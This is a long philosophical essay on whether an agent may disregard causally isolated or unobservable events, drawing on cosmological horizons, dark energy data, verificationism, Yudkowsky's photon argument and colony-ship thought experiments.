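# Should an agent ignore events that are causally isolated from it?

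## What is a causally isolated event, and how does it differ from an unobservable one?

A causally isolated event is one that cannot affect a given agent and that the agent cannot affect. One argument in decision theory (the study of how agents should choose) and ethics is that the agent can ignore such an event because nothing the agent does makes any difference to it. If that is right, only events in causal contact with the agent matter to its decisions, which probably excludes most of the universe.

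"Isolated" and "unobservable" mean different things, though people often confuse them. An event is unobservable for an agent if no information from it can ever reach that agent. An event is affectable if at least one of the agent's available options could cause, prevent or alter it. Many events are observable, but nobody can change them. Less obviously, an agent can affect events that it will never observe. The clearest examples come from cosmology, where they can also be quantified.

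### Light cones and the horizon

Nothing travels faster than light, so an agent acting now can affect only the places and times that a signal it sends now could reach. This region is called the agent's future light cone because, on a graph with space along the bottom and time up the side, the light rays leaving a point spread out in a cone. The agent's past light cone is the set of all events from which a signal could have reached the agent by now, and only those events can have affected it.

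If space did not expand, the future light cones of any two events would eventually overlap, and their effects could meet. But space is expanding, and the expansion has been speeding up for roughly the last six billion years. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space. In their standard model, ΛCDM, the density of dark energy stays constant (it is a "cosmological constant", written Λ) and the acceleration never ends. Under this model, light that leaves Earth today will never reach some galaxies, because the space between them and the light expands too quickly. The boundary between the galaxies it will reach and those it won't is the cosmological event horizon.

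*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates where this boundary and several related ones lie. It uses comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of the universe so that the distance to a far-off galaxy stays roughly the same over time. The part of the universe that people on Earth can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and the part they can observe today has a radius of 46.4 billion. These radii add up to 62.9 billion light years, the farthest that light released at the Big Bang could ever travel, because such light passing through Earth today has already travelled 46.4 billion light years and can travel another 16.5 billion.

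Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the affectable region is far smaller than the observable one. We can still affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe, about 20 billion out of 400 billion on Ord's estimates. Each year about three more move permanently beyond our influence, while about 25 new ones become observable. In about 150 billion years, the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way, will no longer be able to affect anything outside itself.

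These are limits in principle. Photons from today's television broadcasts are travelling toward the edge of the affectable region, but by the time they get there they will be so sparse and stretched that perhaps nobody could detect them. An event must lie inside an agent's future light cone for the agent to affect it, but that is far from enough for any of the agent's options to make a difference worth caring about.

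Observers who wait on Earth will eventually be able to see out to 62.9 billion light years. Travellers who set out now and looked ahead from the edge of the affectable region could see farther, to 79.4 billion. Nobody who starts from here can ever see anything beyond that distance, but the universe almost certainly extends past it. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decisions under risk, cites a lower bound on the universe's size of roughly 7.7 times the observable part, with 99% confidence, and the universe may be infinite. Even at the lower bound, less than 1% of the universe is affectable.

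### If dark energy fades

A horizon exists only if the expansion goes on accelerating, and cosmologists are less sure of that than they were when Ord wrote. The formula shows why the long run is what counts. In the form that appears in *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026), with the speed of light set to 1, the distance to the horizon at time t is

$$R_E = a(t)\int_t^{\infty}\frac{dt'}{a(t')}$$

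where a is the scale factor, the size of space relative to its size today. The integral adds up the ground that light gains in each moment, discounted by how far space has stretched by then. If the total stays finite over an endless future, there is a horizon. If it grows without bound, light sent today eventually reaches every galaxy. Suppose the scale factor ends up growing as a power of time, t to the power p. Then the integral is finite only when p is greater than 1, which is also the condition for the expansion to accelerate. For slower growth the horizon is infinitely far away and, as *Background instability of quintessence model in light of entropy and distance conjecture* (2026) notes, the whole universe is causally connected.

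The doubt about p comes mainly from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies to reconstruct how fast space expanded at different times. Its first three years of data suggest that dark energy is weakening. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* puts the evidence against a cosmological constant at 2.3 standard deviations from DESI alone, 3.1 with data from the cosmic microwave background added, and 2.8 to 4.2 with supernovae as well, depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists require five to claim a discovery. DESI's own team found a similar trend with several methods of reconstruction, but *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) concludes that the matter is still undecided.

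Another galaxy map, the Dark Energy Survey, has not resolved it. In January 2026, Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* reported that two leading cosmological models fit the survey's expansion data equally well. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that by November, the survey's final results did not quite fit the leading theory.

Fading dark energy would remove the event horizon only if it faded enough for the acceleration to stop. Ord points out that dark energy could thin out somewhat as space expands and still drive acceleration, in which case only a finite number of galaxies would ever be affectable, much as before. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) fits the DESI data with a model in which acceleration stops in a little under three billion years, about a fifth of the universe's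 present age. The integral then diverges and there is no event horizon. The paper's statistics give no reason to prefer this model to ΛCDM, though, since a cosmological constant is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the fitted values.

*Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model and finds a 93.8% preference for a transition that may end in the collapse of the universe. If the universe did collapse, light would have only a finite time left to travel. The percentage applies only within that model, and *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls a collapse a remote possibility.

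DESI's full five-year analysis should come out in 2027. It will give a more precise history of the universe's expansion, but the horizon depends on how the universe expands over the endless future. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) notes that the usual formulas for changing dark energy describe the expansion seen so far but don't determine its long-term course. Ord's figures are best read as the figures for ΛCDM, which is still the standard model but may be wrong about future expansion.

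The philosophical question would remain even if there were no horizon, because much closer events can be causally isolated from a mortal agent. If a storm breaks out this year on a planet 100 light years away, a person on Earth who will die in fifty years is already too late to affect it, and its light will arrive after her death. The storm is causally isolated from her, whatever dark energy does. A civilisation that lasts will see the storm in a century, so the horizon matters mainly for agents that last a very long time, or for events that no successor could ever learn of.

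### Observing and affecting

Whether an agent can observe an event and whether it can affect the event are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | The agent can affect it | The agent cannot affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can observe it** | A neighbour's illness | Ancient Egypt |
| **The agent can never observe it** | Life in a colony whose ship will cross the horizon | Events in a galaxy that has always been beyond the horizon |

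In the ordinary case, we can both observe an event and affect it. If a neighbour is ill, we can hear the coughing and bring soup. We can still learn about ancient Egypt from its tombs and papyri, but nothing anyone does now will change what happened there.

Suppose a ship leaves Earth at close to the speed of light to found a colony in a galaxy 12 billion light years away. The ship can get there because the galaxy is inside the affectable region. But Ord puts the farthest point from which a traveller could return or send a message home at half the affectable radius, about 8.2 billion light years. Beyond that point the crew can never report back, so no one on Earth will ever know what happens in the colony. Even so, the colony's existence depends on someone's decision to launch the ship.

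A galaxy 90 billion light years away belongs in the last cell. Not even a signal sent from here at the Big Bang could have reached it, and no traveller from Earth could get far enough to see it. Its events are unobservable, and nobody here can affect them. Only events in this cell are causally isolated, whereas all events in the bottom row are unobservable. The fact that an agent will never find out about something is therefore not enough to show that it is isolated, as the colony example demonstrates.

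The four cells should be used to sort events rather than galaxies, because different parts of a galaxy's history can belong in different cells. For example, astronomers on Earth can see a galaxy about 31 billion light years away as it looked when it was young, but however long they wait, they will only ever see what happened there in the first 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Its early history belongs in the cell with ancient Egypt. What is happening there today is causally isolated from anyone who stays on Earth.

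Whether an event is causally isolated or only unobservable also depends on when the agent is choosing. *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, an online essay, uses a colony ship as an example. One commenter on the essay explains that the colony is in the future light cone of the sender's current self, but no future self of the sender is in the colony's future light cone. At launch, Earth can affect the colonists' lives but can't observe them. For some billions of years afterwards, Earth could still send advice that would reach the colony, but it could never receive a reply. Once the affectable region shrinks to less than 12 billion light years, new messages no longer get through, and whatever happens in the colony from then on is causally isolated from Earth.

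Another commenter on the same essay objects that nothing can leave one's light cone. This is true in the sense that an event's place in space and time is fixed, but the agent moves, and its later light cones differ from its earlier ones. "Causally isolated" is short for "causally isolated from this agent at this time", and for a decision the relevant time is when the agent chooses. A sender who is still deciding whether to launch therefore cannot use the colony's later isolation as a reason to ignore it.

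### An agent's causal closure

An agent's causal closure is everything connected to it by cause and effect. The term can refer to several regions of vastly different sizes, depending on which way the chains of cause and effect may run. In the standard model, with Earth as the agent's location, Ord's radii are as follows.

| Direction of the chains | What the closure takes in | Radius (billion light years) |
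|---|---|---|
| Forwards, to effects | Everything the agent can still affect | 16.5 |
| Backwards, to causes | Everything that can have affected the agent by now | 46.4 |
| Backwards, then forwards | Everything that a cause in the agent's past can also affect | 109.3 |
| Any shared cause or shared effect, at any time | Everything with some causal link to this location | 125.8 |

By volume, the last of these regions is more than 400 times the size of the first. The galaxy at 90 billion light years is as isolated from Earth as anything could be, yet a disturbance halfway between the two, shortly after the Big Bang, could have affected both. A closure that allows chains through common causes therefore includes nearly everything that shares our early universe, even isolated events. If the chains can reverse direction any number of times, the closure has no edge, because, as Ord notes, a chain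 of causally connected places links any two locations, even if the two share neither a past nor a future.

*The Fabric of Real Things*, an essay from the same online collection, proposes a test that allows chains through common causes: a statement is about the real world only if one can find its subject by tracing causal links from oneself. A ship beyond the horizon passes because the speaker can trace links back to the shipyard she once saw, then forward to the ship. This may be a sensible test of what people can talk about, but it is useless as a test of what they can change. Anyone who says that an agent's causal closure marks the limit of what matters in its choices must therefore mean the smallest version, which contains only effects.

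Philosophers of mind use a similar term, the "causal closure of the physical", for the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The thesis comes up in arguments about whether a non-physical mind could move a body. It concerns what sorts of causes there are and is unrelated to how far any particular agent's influence extends.

### The isolation argument

With the terms in place, the argument from the opening paragraph takes three steps.

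1. An agent's reasons to choose one option over another come from differences between the options.
2. A causally isolated event is the same whichever option the agent takes.
3. So a causally isolated event gives the agent no reason to choose one option over another.

In the simplest case, the value of the isolated part cancels out. Suppose one option makes the affectable part of the world worth 10, another makes it worth 7, and the isolated part is worth b either way. If the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, the first option is better by (10 + b) − (7 + b) = 3 whatever b is, so the agent doesn't need even a rough estimate of b.

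Step 2 relies on only half of the definition of isolation, that the agent cannot affect the event. The step doesn't depend on whether the event can affect the agent. So if the argument is sound, it covers the entire right-hand column of the first table, ancient Egypt as well as the far galaxy.

An event that an agent cannot affect can still bear on its choice as evidence, if the agent can observe it. A doctor cannot change the course of an epidemic that ended a century ago, but she may learn from its records which treatment will work tomorrow. No records reach the agent from an isolated event, so it cannot bear on the choice as evidence either. The argument is put in terms of isolated events because it applies most clearly to them.

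The isolation argument covers only events that are the same whichever option the agent chooses. One comment under *Belief in the Implied Invisible* holds that a photon that has left for good is no longer worth caring about, because it will never affect you or anything that affects you. This resembles the isolation argument but relies on the opposite direction of cause, from the event to the agent. By that reasoning, the colonists on the colony ship wouldn't matter even before launch. The isolation argument doesn't have this consequence, because the sender's choice determines whether the colonists live at all.

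Both premises can be disputed. On some theories, an event that is the same under every option can still change how much the differences between the options are worth, which gives rise to the ancient Egypt objection in population ethics. The subtraction above worked because the values were simply added. Step 2 is plainly true if "the same" means that no option causes the event to go differently, but less plainly true if the agent's choice can be evidence about an event it does not cause.

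Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than the claim that isolated events "do not matter". Some people who say this mean that the events do not exist. A reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* takes roughly this view, reasoning that a universe that stops at the edge of his light cones would give him all the same experiences. *Concluding Perspective*, an essay on cosmology, raises a natural question for such a view: is a galaxy that will never come into sight any less real than one that will in a trillion years?

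Others may grant that the events exist but deny that anything beyond the horizon, even a happy or miserable life, is good or bad. That is hard to believe because horizons are symmetrical. If there are people in the galaxy at 90 billion light years, Earth is beyond their horizon, and by the same rule everything that happens here would be worthless too.

The isolation argument supports neither of these claims. Its conclusion is only that isolated events do not bear on choice, and an agent can accept that while believing that the far galaxy exists and hoping that its inhabitants are well. Likewise, showing that a ship does not stop existing at the horizon refutes the claim about existence but not the claim about choice. *Exceeding Expectations* treats welfare in the part of the universe unaffected by our choices as real and valuable, but still examines whether uncertainty about how much of it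 there is should change which risks an agent takes here.

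## Is there reason to believe in events that can never be observed?

The isolation argument presupposes that isolated events happen and concerns only whether they bear on choice. That question would not arise if no such events existed, or if sentences about them had no meaning. Denying that the sentences have meaning is more radical than denying that the events exist, because a sentence must mean something to be false. It is also the older position.

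### The verification principle

In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a group of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna, wanted a test to separate science from metaphysics. They proposed that a sentence states a fact only if some experience would count for or against it. Lewis (1934), who was outside the group, explained in *Experience and meaning* that, on this view, an assertion is meaningless unless the person making it can specify the experiences that would verify it. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, defended the view in his reply, *Meaning and verification* (1936), where he wrote, "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." His model was Einstein, who explained what it means for two distant events to be simultaneous by describing a way to find out whether they are.

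Schlick's "verifiable" is loose enough to allow talk of a galaxy beyond the horizon, even though nobody on Earth could ever find out what happens there. He argues that meaning depends on whether verification is logically possible, not on whether it is empirically possible, meaning compatible with the laws of nature. Empirical possibility comes in degrees (he can surely lift a book, and perhaps a table), whereas a sentence either means something or doesn't. People also have to know what a sentence means before they can investigate whether circumstances allow anyone to check it. A circumstance such as a cosmological horizon can stop people on Earth from checking whether a ship is still flying, but they still know what it would be like to stand on the deck and look.

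A. J. Ayer, who brought the doctrine to Britain in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), made a similar allowance. The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a set of course notes, quotes his example of mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could yet take anyone to look, but Ayer counted the claim that they exist as meaningful because he knew which observations would settle it. He dismissed a sentence about "the Absolute" taking part in evolution and progress as nonsense because he could conceive of no observation relevant to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he also let the meaning of a statement about the past include the evidence one would have if one could travel back to that time. A statement about a storm in a galaxy beyond the horizon deserves the same treatment, so its meaning should include the evidence one would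 have if one could travel there.

A stricter principle would tie meaning to what a particular person can still find out. A commenter on *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a 2020 essay defending verificationism, raises a difficult case for this principle. Someone rolls a die, sees a six and then erases the memory, so nobody can verify the result any more. It would be strange if erasing the memory made "the die landed on six" meaningless.

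Even the looser principle has never had a satisfactory formulation. If a meaningful sentence must follow from some set of observations, "arsenic is poisonous" fails, because no finite number of poisonings entails a general law. If a meaningful sentence must instead be one that observations could refute, "there is at least one red swan" fails, because no finite search rules out a red swan somewhere else. A principle that accepts sentences passing either test still excludes "every liquid has a boiling point", which no finite set of observations can prove or disprove, and probably every sentence about electrons.

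Ayer therefore proposed a weaker test, under which a sentence was meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entailed an observation that those premises alone did not. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every sentence passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together entail "this is red", which the premise alone does not, so the test counts a nonsensical sentence as meaningful.

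In 1946 Ayer restricted the extra premises to ones that were true by definition or had already passed the test. Three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that this didn't work either. Let O₁, O₂ and O₃ be unrelated observation sentences, and let S be any sentence at all. Church's premise was

$$(\neg O_1 \wedge O_2)\ \vee\ (O_3 \wedge \neg S)$$

which reads "either O₁ is false and O₂ is true, or O₃ is true and S is false". If O₁ is true, the first half fails and O₃ follows, so the premise passes Ayer's test. If S is true, the second half fails and O₂ follows. So S, joined to a legitimate premise, entails an observation, and S passes too. (If the premise entails O₂ by itself, a similar argument lets in the negation of S.)

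Ayer still believed that evidence and meaning were closely connected, but he thought philosophers would need a good theory of confirmation before they could say how. He may have been right about the connection. But the verification principle can't justify dismissing isolated events, because some versions of it rule out ordinary science and others rule out nothing. Schlick and Ayer also both interpreted it in a way that allows for such events.

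Critics also charge that the principle fails its own test, since no observation would verify it. Schlick's answer was that he was describing how people actually give sentences meaning, not proposing a theory. If so, ordinary usage decides which sentences are meaningful, and people have no trouble understanding the sentence "the ship is still out there".

### A cake in the Sun

*The Fabric of Real Things* gives the sillier example of a claim that on 22 March 2003, the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. This claim is just as easy to understand, and it describes a way the atoms could have been. It is surely false, though no one will ever be able to test it. No test could distinguish it from the claim that the centre of the Sun held its usual hydrogen and helium at that moment, so anyone who calls the first claim meaningless for lack of a test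 has to say the same about the second.

The example is a problem only for crude verificationists. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] No Logical Positivist I* observes that a positivist can start from the testable claim that "chocolate cakes rarely materialise spontaneously" and infer that a cake was unlikely to appear in the Sun. The positivist is then using evidence from places that people can observe to draw a conclusion about a place that they can't.

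### The photon argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the cake, uses the same kind of inference in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. Suppose someone sends a photon, a particle of light, into one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. Once it crosses the horizon, nothing that happens to it can affect any later observation on Earth. Yudkowsky argues that the photon still exists.

1. Observations support certain laws of physics, because these are the simplest laws that fit the evidence. The probabilities belong to the laws.
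2. Given that someone released the photon, the laws imply that it goes on travelling.
3. If one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. So the photon's continued existence is at least as probable as the laws.
4. For the photon to vanish at the horizon, there would have to be an additional law that deletes things there. No evidence supports one, and it would make physics more complicated.

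The additional law would also be peculiar, because a physicist would have to mention Earth to state it. A photon that crosses Earth's horizon may still be well within the horizon of an observer elsewhere.

Yudkowsky says that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. One commenter replies that this proves nothing, because physicists adopted the conservation law because of experiments and would give it up if things did vanish. The commenter has a point, since conservation with an exception at the horizon fits every experiment so far as well as conservation without one. We can therefore choose between them only by their simplicity.

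Yudkowsky measures simplicity by description length. He cites two formal methods that do this, Solomonoff induction and minimum message length, which start by giving each hypothesis h a probability that shrinks with the number of bits L(h) needed to write it down:

$$P(h) \propto 2^{-L(h)}$$

Each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability. A theory 100 bits long has about 2¹⁰⁰ rivals of the same length, and it takes roughly 100 bits of evidence to single it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the deletion law takes 20 bits to write. Physics with the deletion law then starts out 2²⁰ (about a million) times less probable than physics without it. Since both versions predict the same observations on Earth, no evidence will ever change this ratio.

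Complexity here means the length of the laws, however many objects obey them. Yudkowsky compares the laws to a program that simulates a universe. Adding galaxies increases the memory the program needs but doesn't make its code longer. He recalls reading, though he couldn't find the source, that people once used Occam's razor (the rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity) to argue that the Milky Way could not be made of millions of stars. Anyone who applied the razor to the number of objects would have been wrong each time astronomers found that the universe was bigger than previously thought.

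Yudkowsky denies that his argument reduces to a prior preference for photons that persist. He says he assigns probability only to the laws, which imply that the photon persists. Given the calculation above, the difference seems smaller than he suggests, because his argument still depends on a prior preference for some sets of laws over others. But we rely on the same preference even when no horizon is involved. When we expect the sun to rise tomorrow, we reject laws that have held until today and will fail tomorrow, even though they fit all the past evidence too.

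### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky distinguishes implied from additional invisibles to explain why believing in a photon that people can never detect doesn't justify believing in every undetectable thing. The photon is an implied invisible, because its existence follows from laws that people have tested on things they can see. An additional invisible is a further claim that doesn't follow from such laws, for example that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out, or that the Flying Spaghetti Monster ate it. He allows that some such claims may be true, such as the collision with dust. But because no evidence about an additional invisible will ever come in, his rule is to leave it at its prior probability.

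Yudkowsky admits that there are exceptions in theory. One would be a claim that if you ever say the word "Niblick", undetectable demons will torture an astronomically large number of victims somewhere no one can check. The claim is absurdly improbable, but the number of victims can be made large enough to outweigh the improbability. He says he can't think of a real case like this.

A more practical difficulty is working out how much the laws imply. The photon is an easy case because somebody released it. Nobody has any record of a galaxy 90 billion light years away, and the laws of physics alone don't imply that there is one. To believe in it, we also have to assume that space continues that far and contains roughly the same sorts of things there as here.

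Manchak (2025) explains in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* that observation can't fully support this assumption, even in principle. One universe is observationally indistinguishable from another if every past light cone in the first has an exact copy somewhere in the second. An observer in the first universe then couldn't tell which of the two she was in, no matter where or when she looked. Manchak proved that in general relativity nearly every universe is observationally indistinguishable from some different universe. The only exceptions are universes with a point from which everything is visible.

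The proof builds the second universe out of infinitely many copies of the first. It cuts slits in each copy, outside the past light cone that the copy has to preserve, and joins them to link the copies in a chain of wormholes. This leaves all the local properties of space and time unchanged, so assuming that the same local laws hold everywhere doesn't rule out the second universe.

Description length presumably favours the original universe over the chain, because the chain also includes all the wormholes. Manchak accepts that such constructions are artificial, but argues that ruling them out requires an assumption about the universe as a whole that observation can't supply. The usual candidate is the Copernican principle, that our region is typical. He is wary of it because it extrapolates from a tiny sample to the whole universe. So the case for the distant galaxy is weaker than the case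 for the photon, but still good. The edge of the observable region depends on how long light has been travelling, which gives no reason to expect matter to stop there.

### Objections from readers

The comments under the photon essay contain three serious objections. One commenter says that existence is a relation between things, not a property that a thing has by itself. On this view, the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer interact with him or with anything that interacts with him. The commenter calls the question of whether it exists relative to anything else undefined and irrelevant.

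If "exists relative to him" just means "can interact with him", it only repeats that the photon is isolated, which nobody disputes. But the rest of the claim has a definite meaning, because the laws that describe photons determine what would happen if this one met an atom out there. Relative existence also doesn't divide the universe neatly, since a galaxy halfway to the horizon can interact both with Earth and with things that Earth can't reach. Another reader asks whether passengers on a departing spaceship should worry that Earth will stop existing during the trip.

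Another commenter objects to how Yudkowsky counts description length, arguing that no one can reproduce a physics simulation's predictions without the particles' starting positions. Those positions are therefore part of the description, and a larger universe has more of them. Yudkowsky concedes this for theories whose predictions depend on the exact initial conditions. Others reply that the starting state may have a very short description. The program would then need only the laws of quantum mechanics and the conditions at the Big Bang to generate everything else.

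It also needs an address that specifies where in the universe the observations come from. A bigger universe needs a longer address, but the length grows slowly. Specifying one of the 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe takes about 39 bits, and only three more if there are 7.7 times as many galaxies. One commenter adds that the address need only be precise enough to predict the next observation.

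None of this is evidence against the photon, which the description already includes because of its release. The objection has some force for regions that no one has ever seen. If their starting state were irregular and had to be listed piece by piece, a universe without them would be simpler to describe. But the early universe appears to have been very nearly uniform, so specifying where the universe ends may take more bits than describing one that continues.

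Still other readers, including the one whose universe stops at his light cones, think the belief is pointless because it changes nothing in experience. *This Territory Does Not Exist* develops this into a general position. It agrees that saying the photon disappears would be silly, but claims that "the photon exists" has no meaning beyond what it leads people to expect. On this view, physics is a map for predicting experience, and the photon is on the map, but there is no further fact about whether anything corresponds to it. "These equations describe the universe" is then an additional belief beyond "these equations describe my expectations".

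The essay also uses Solomonoff induction to argue against Yudkowsky. The method predicts by averaging over many programs, which may contain quite different objects, so it doesn't yield a list of what exists. This seems right. Description length can show which programs predict well, but treating the shortest one as a true account of the world is a further step. In the comments, defenders of realism say that the step is worth taking because it explains why science works. The essay's author replies that "observations are well predicted by inductive formulas" explains just as much, and neither side convinces the other.

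This disagreement may not matter for the question of isolated events, because the essay applies its position to our own world and to whether other people have inner experiences, not just to what lies beyond the horizon. The essay grants that this makes altruism hard to justify, but says that helping colonists beyond the horizon is no more of a problem than helping somebody nearby, and that it probably all "adds up to normality". Someone who accepts this view therefore has no more reason to disregard an isolated stranger than a neighbour.

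### Horizon complementarity

One comment raises a challenge from physics, suggesting that, as seen from Earth, a ship never crosses the horizon and a scrambled trace of it eventually comes back as radiation. This idea comes from work on black holes. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow information to be destroyed or copied, but a black hole seems to do one or the other. From outside, its horizon behaves like a hot membrane that absorbs whatever falls in and radiates the information back out, scrambled. A person falling in notices nothing unusual and carries the same information inside. Leonard Susskind and other physicists proposed black hole complementarity, the idea that there is only one copy, which the two observers describe differently, and that nobody can ever see the information in both places.

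Dyson, Lindesay and Susskind extend it to cosmology in *Is There Really a de Sitter/CFT Duality* (2002). If dark energy stays constant, our universe will come to resemble de Sitter space, an empty universe whose expansion never stops accelerating. Its horizon is much like that of a black hole, except that it surrounds the observer, who seems to be in a finite closed cavity. The horizon even has a temperature. In *The information paradox and the locality bound* (2004), Giddings and Lippert give it as

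$$T = \frac{1}{2\pi R}$$

in units where the constants of nature equal 1, with R the distance to the horizon. For a horizon 16.5 billion light years away, that is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, so no one should expect to read a ship's fate in the radiation any time soon.

The extended idea, horizon complementarity, has a mild version and a radical one. In the mild version, physics inside the horizon is self-contained, so an observer can describe everything she will ever see without mentioning anything outside. Freivogel and Susskind call this claim "not particularly controversial" in *A Framework for the Landscape* (2004). The mild version is compatible with any number of independent galaxies existing farther out.

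The radical version is that events outside the horizon aren't independent of events inside it. As McInnes puts it in *Horizon Complementarity and Casimir Violations of the Null Energy Condition* (2008), the variables that one observer uses "are sufficient to describe an entire universe, of whatever size". Describing the storm in the far galaxy would then be another way of describing something on our side of the horizon. *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (Boddy, Carroll and Pollack, 2014) contrasts this with the ordinary picture, in which things cross the horizon and continue through a larger space. Under complementarity, the horizon effectively absorbs them and they eventually return.

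Horizon complementarity is very speculative. In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002), Dyson, Kleban and Susskind assume it and ask what follows. *Critical Reviews of Causal Patch Measure over the Multiverse* (2009) says only what cosmologists should do "if" complementarity is a fundamental principle of quantum gravity. Giddings and Lippert leave open whether complementarity holds in de Sitter space, and add that a stable de Sitter space may not be possible. Even the original idea about black holes is disputed. In 2012 Joseph Polchinski and three colleagues argued that it is inconsistent, because it requires the same radiation to be fully entangled with two different systems, which quantum mechanics forbids.

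A further complication arises if dark energy fades and the expansion of the universe stops accelerating. Danielsson's *Lectures on string theory and cosmology* (2004) considers an object that has receded towards the horizon by the time this happens. The object eventually comes back into view. If its information had already returned as radiation, there would be two copies of it, which complementarity was meant to prevent. Danielsson answers that hardly any radiation would have returned by then, so the object would reappear and it would be natural to say that it had been there the whole time.

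Even if the radical version of complementarity were true, it wouldn't mean that the ship had ceased to exist. The crew's description of their voyage would be as valid as Earth's description of a warm horizon. But it would be doubtful whether the ship was ever isolated, since the same underlying facts would include both it and us. Complementarity also doesn't affect events that are isolated for reasons other than a cosmological horizon. The storm 100 light years away is isolated only because human lives are too short for a signal to cross that distance, and no physicist doubts that it could be raining there.

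There is reason to believe in some isolated events, though with more confidence in a nearby storm than in a particular galaxy 90 billion light years away. That doesn't mean the belief should affect what anyone does. One commenter on the photon essay rejects any model of the world in which every action is equally good, "not as false, but as utterly useless". Someone could do the same and still believe that the photon exists.

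## Do the effects of an act count if the agent will never observe them?

The isolation argument doesn't cover events that the agent can cause or prevent but will never observe, because these events depend on which option the agent chooses. People sometimes dismiss them anyway, on the similar-sounding grounds that nobody here will ever know about them.

### The colony ship

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes a colony ship whose passengers can never send a message back to Earth. Yudkowsky asks whether it is worth launching purely for the sake of the people who will live happily at its destination.

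Suppose the launch reduces the welfare of people on Earth by 1 unit, a successful colony would contain 1,000 units, and the ship has a 10% chance of success. If everything else in the universe is worth b, launching has an expected value of b − 1 + (0.1 × 1,000) and not launching is worth b, so launching is better by 99. The value of everything else cancels out, as it does in the isolation argument, but the colony's value remains because the colony can exist only if the ship leaves. The result is the same whether or not Earth ever hears from the colonists.

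A second ship might be bound for a nearer galaxy, 8 billion light years away, from which a message could just reach home. If the two ships have the same costs and prospects, they differ only in that message, which would arrive billions of years after the person who authorised the launch had died, so she will hear nothing from either ship. If that is a good reason not to send the far ship, it is an equally good reason not to send the near one, and also a good reason not to bury nuclear waste deeply enough to stop it leaking in ten thousand years.

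The lack of news does matter in practice, because people on Earth can't learn from the colonists' mistakes before launching another ship. The sender should also be warier of her 10% estimate, since no result will expose an error in it. These considerations may lower the expected value of the far ship or favour the near one, but they give no reason to count the colonists' welfare as zero.

One commenter on the essay argues that all the effects of a choice are out of the chooser's reach in this way. A person can't interact with his future self and can only act now in ways that shape it. Hunger makes him "manufacture" a well-fed future self, the commenter says, and compassion makes him manufacture another person who feels good. An egoist can reply that the future self is still him, whereas a colonist isn't. But then his objection to the colony is that the colonists are other people, not that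 he will never hear from them.

### The sealed box

The same commenter also imagines putting a person in a black box that he has programmed to torture them for fifty years and then destroy all the evidence, so that nobody can ever observe what happened. He can't interact with the victim, just as he can't interact with a photon that has left for good. He still gives the box "a distinct negative value", which he attributes to one of his stronger inbuilt drives.

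A drive is not an argument, and someone who lacked it might not care, but there is also an argument. The torture happens only if he programs the box, and the person inside would suffer fifty years of agony. Destroying the evidence would keep other people from finding out, but it would not make the agony any less painful.

Two versions of the box show how being unable to observe an outcome differs from being unable to affect it. Suppose someone else built the box and has already started it. In the first version, it has a switch on the outside but no window. A passer-by who knows what the switch does can stop the torture, though she will never see or hear the result. She has an overwhelming reason to press it. In the second version, the box has a window but no switch, so she can watch the torture but can't affect it. She may be horrified, but the victim's suffering gives her no reason to choose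 one action over another, because it will be the same whatever she does.

When an agent can't change something, her options don't differ in that respect, but they can differ enormously in effects she will never learn about. To infer from her future ignorance that she can disregard those effects, she would need two more premises: that only her own welfare gives her reasons to act, and that nothing can change her welfare without entering her experience. An agent who accepted both could ignore the colony. She would also have to regard a convincing fake launch as just as good as a real one, since both would give her the same satisfaction.

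Anyone who cares about other people for their own sake rejects the premise about reasons. The premise about welfare is harder to assess.

### The experience requirement

James Griffin called this premise the "experience requirement" in his book *Well-Being* (1986). Philosophers have used the phrase in more than one way. In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) recommends using it only for the claim that anything that affects a person's welfare, for better or worse, must enter that person's experience.

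The requirement concerns the person whose welfare is at stake, who need not be the agent. The colonists will experience their own lives, and the victim in the box will experience the torture, so both cases meet the requirement even though the agent observes nothing. At most, the requirement lets an agent ignore effects that the people affected will never experience either.

Thomas Nagel describes such an effect in his essay *Death* (1970). A man's friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him, but treat him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. If the experience requirement is true, nothing bad has happened to him. The requirement implies that betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes people unhappy. Nagel thinks that discovering it makes them unhappy because being betrayed is already bad. His case reverses the torture box, since the friends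 know about the betrayal and the man does not.

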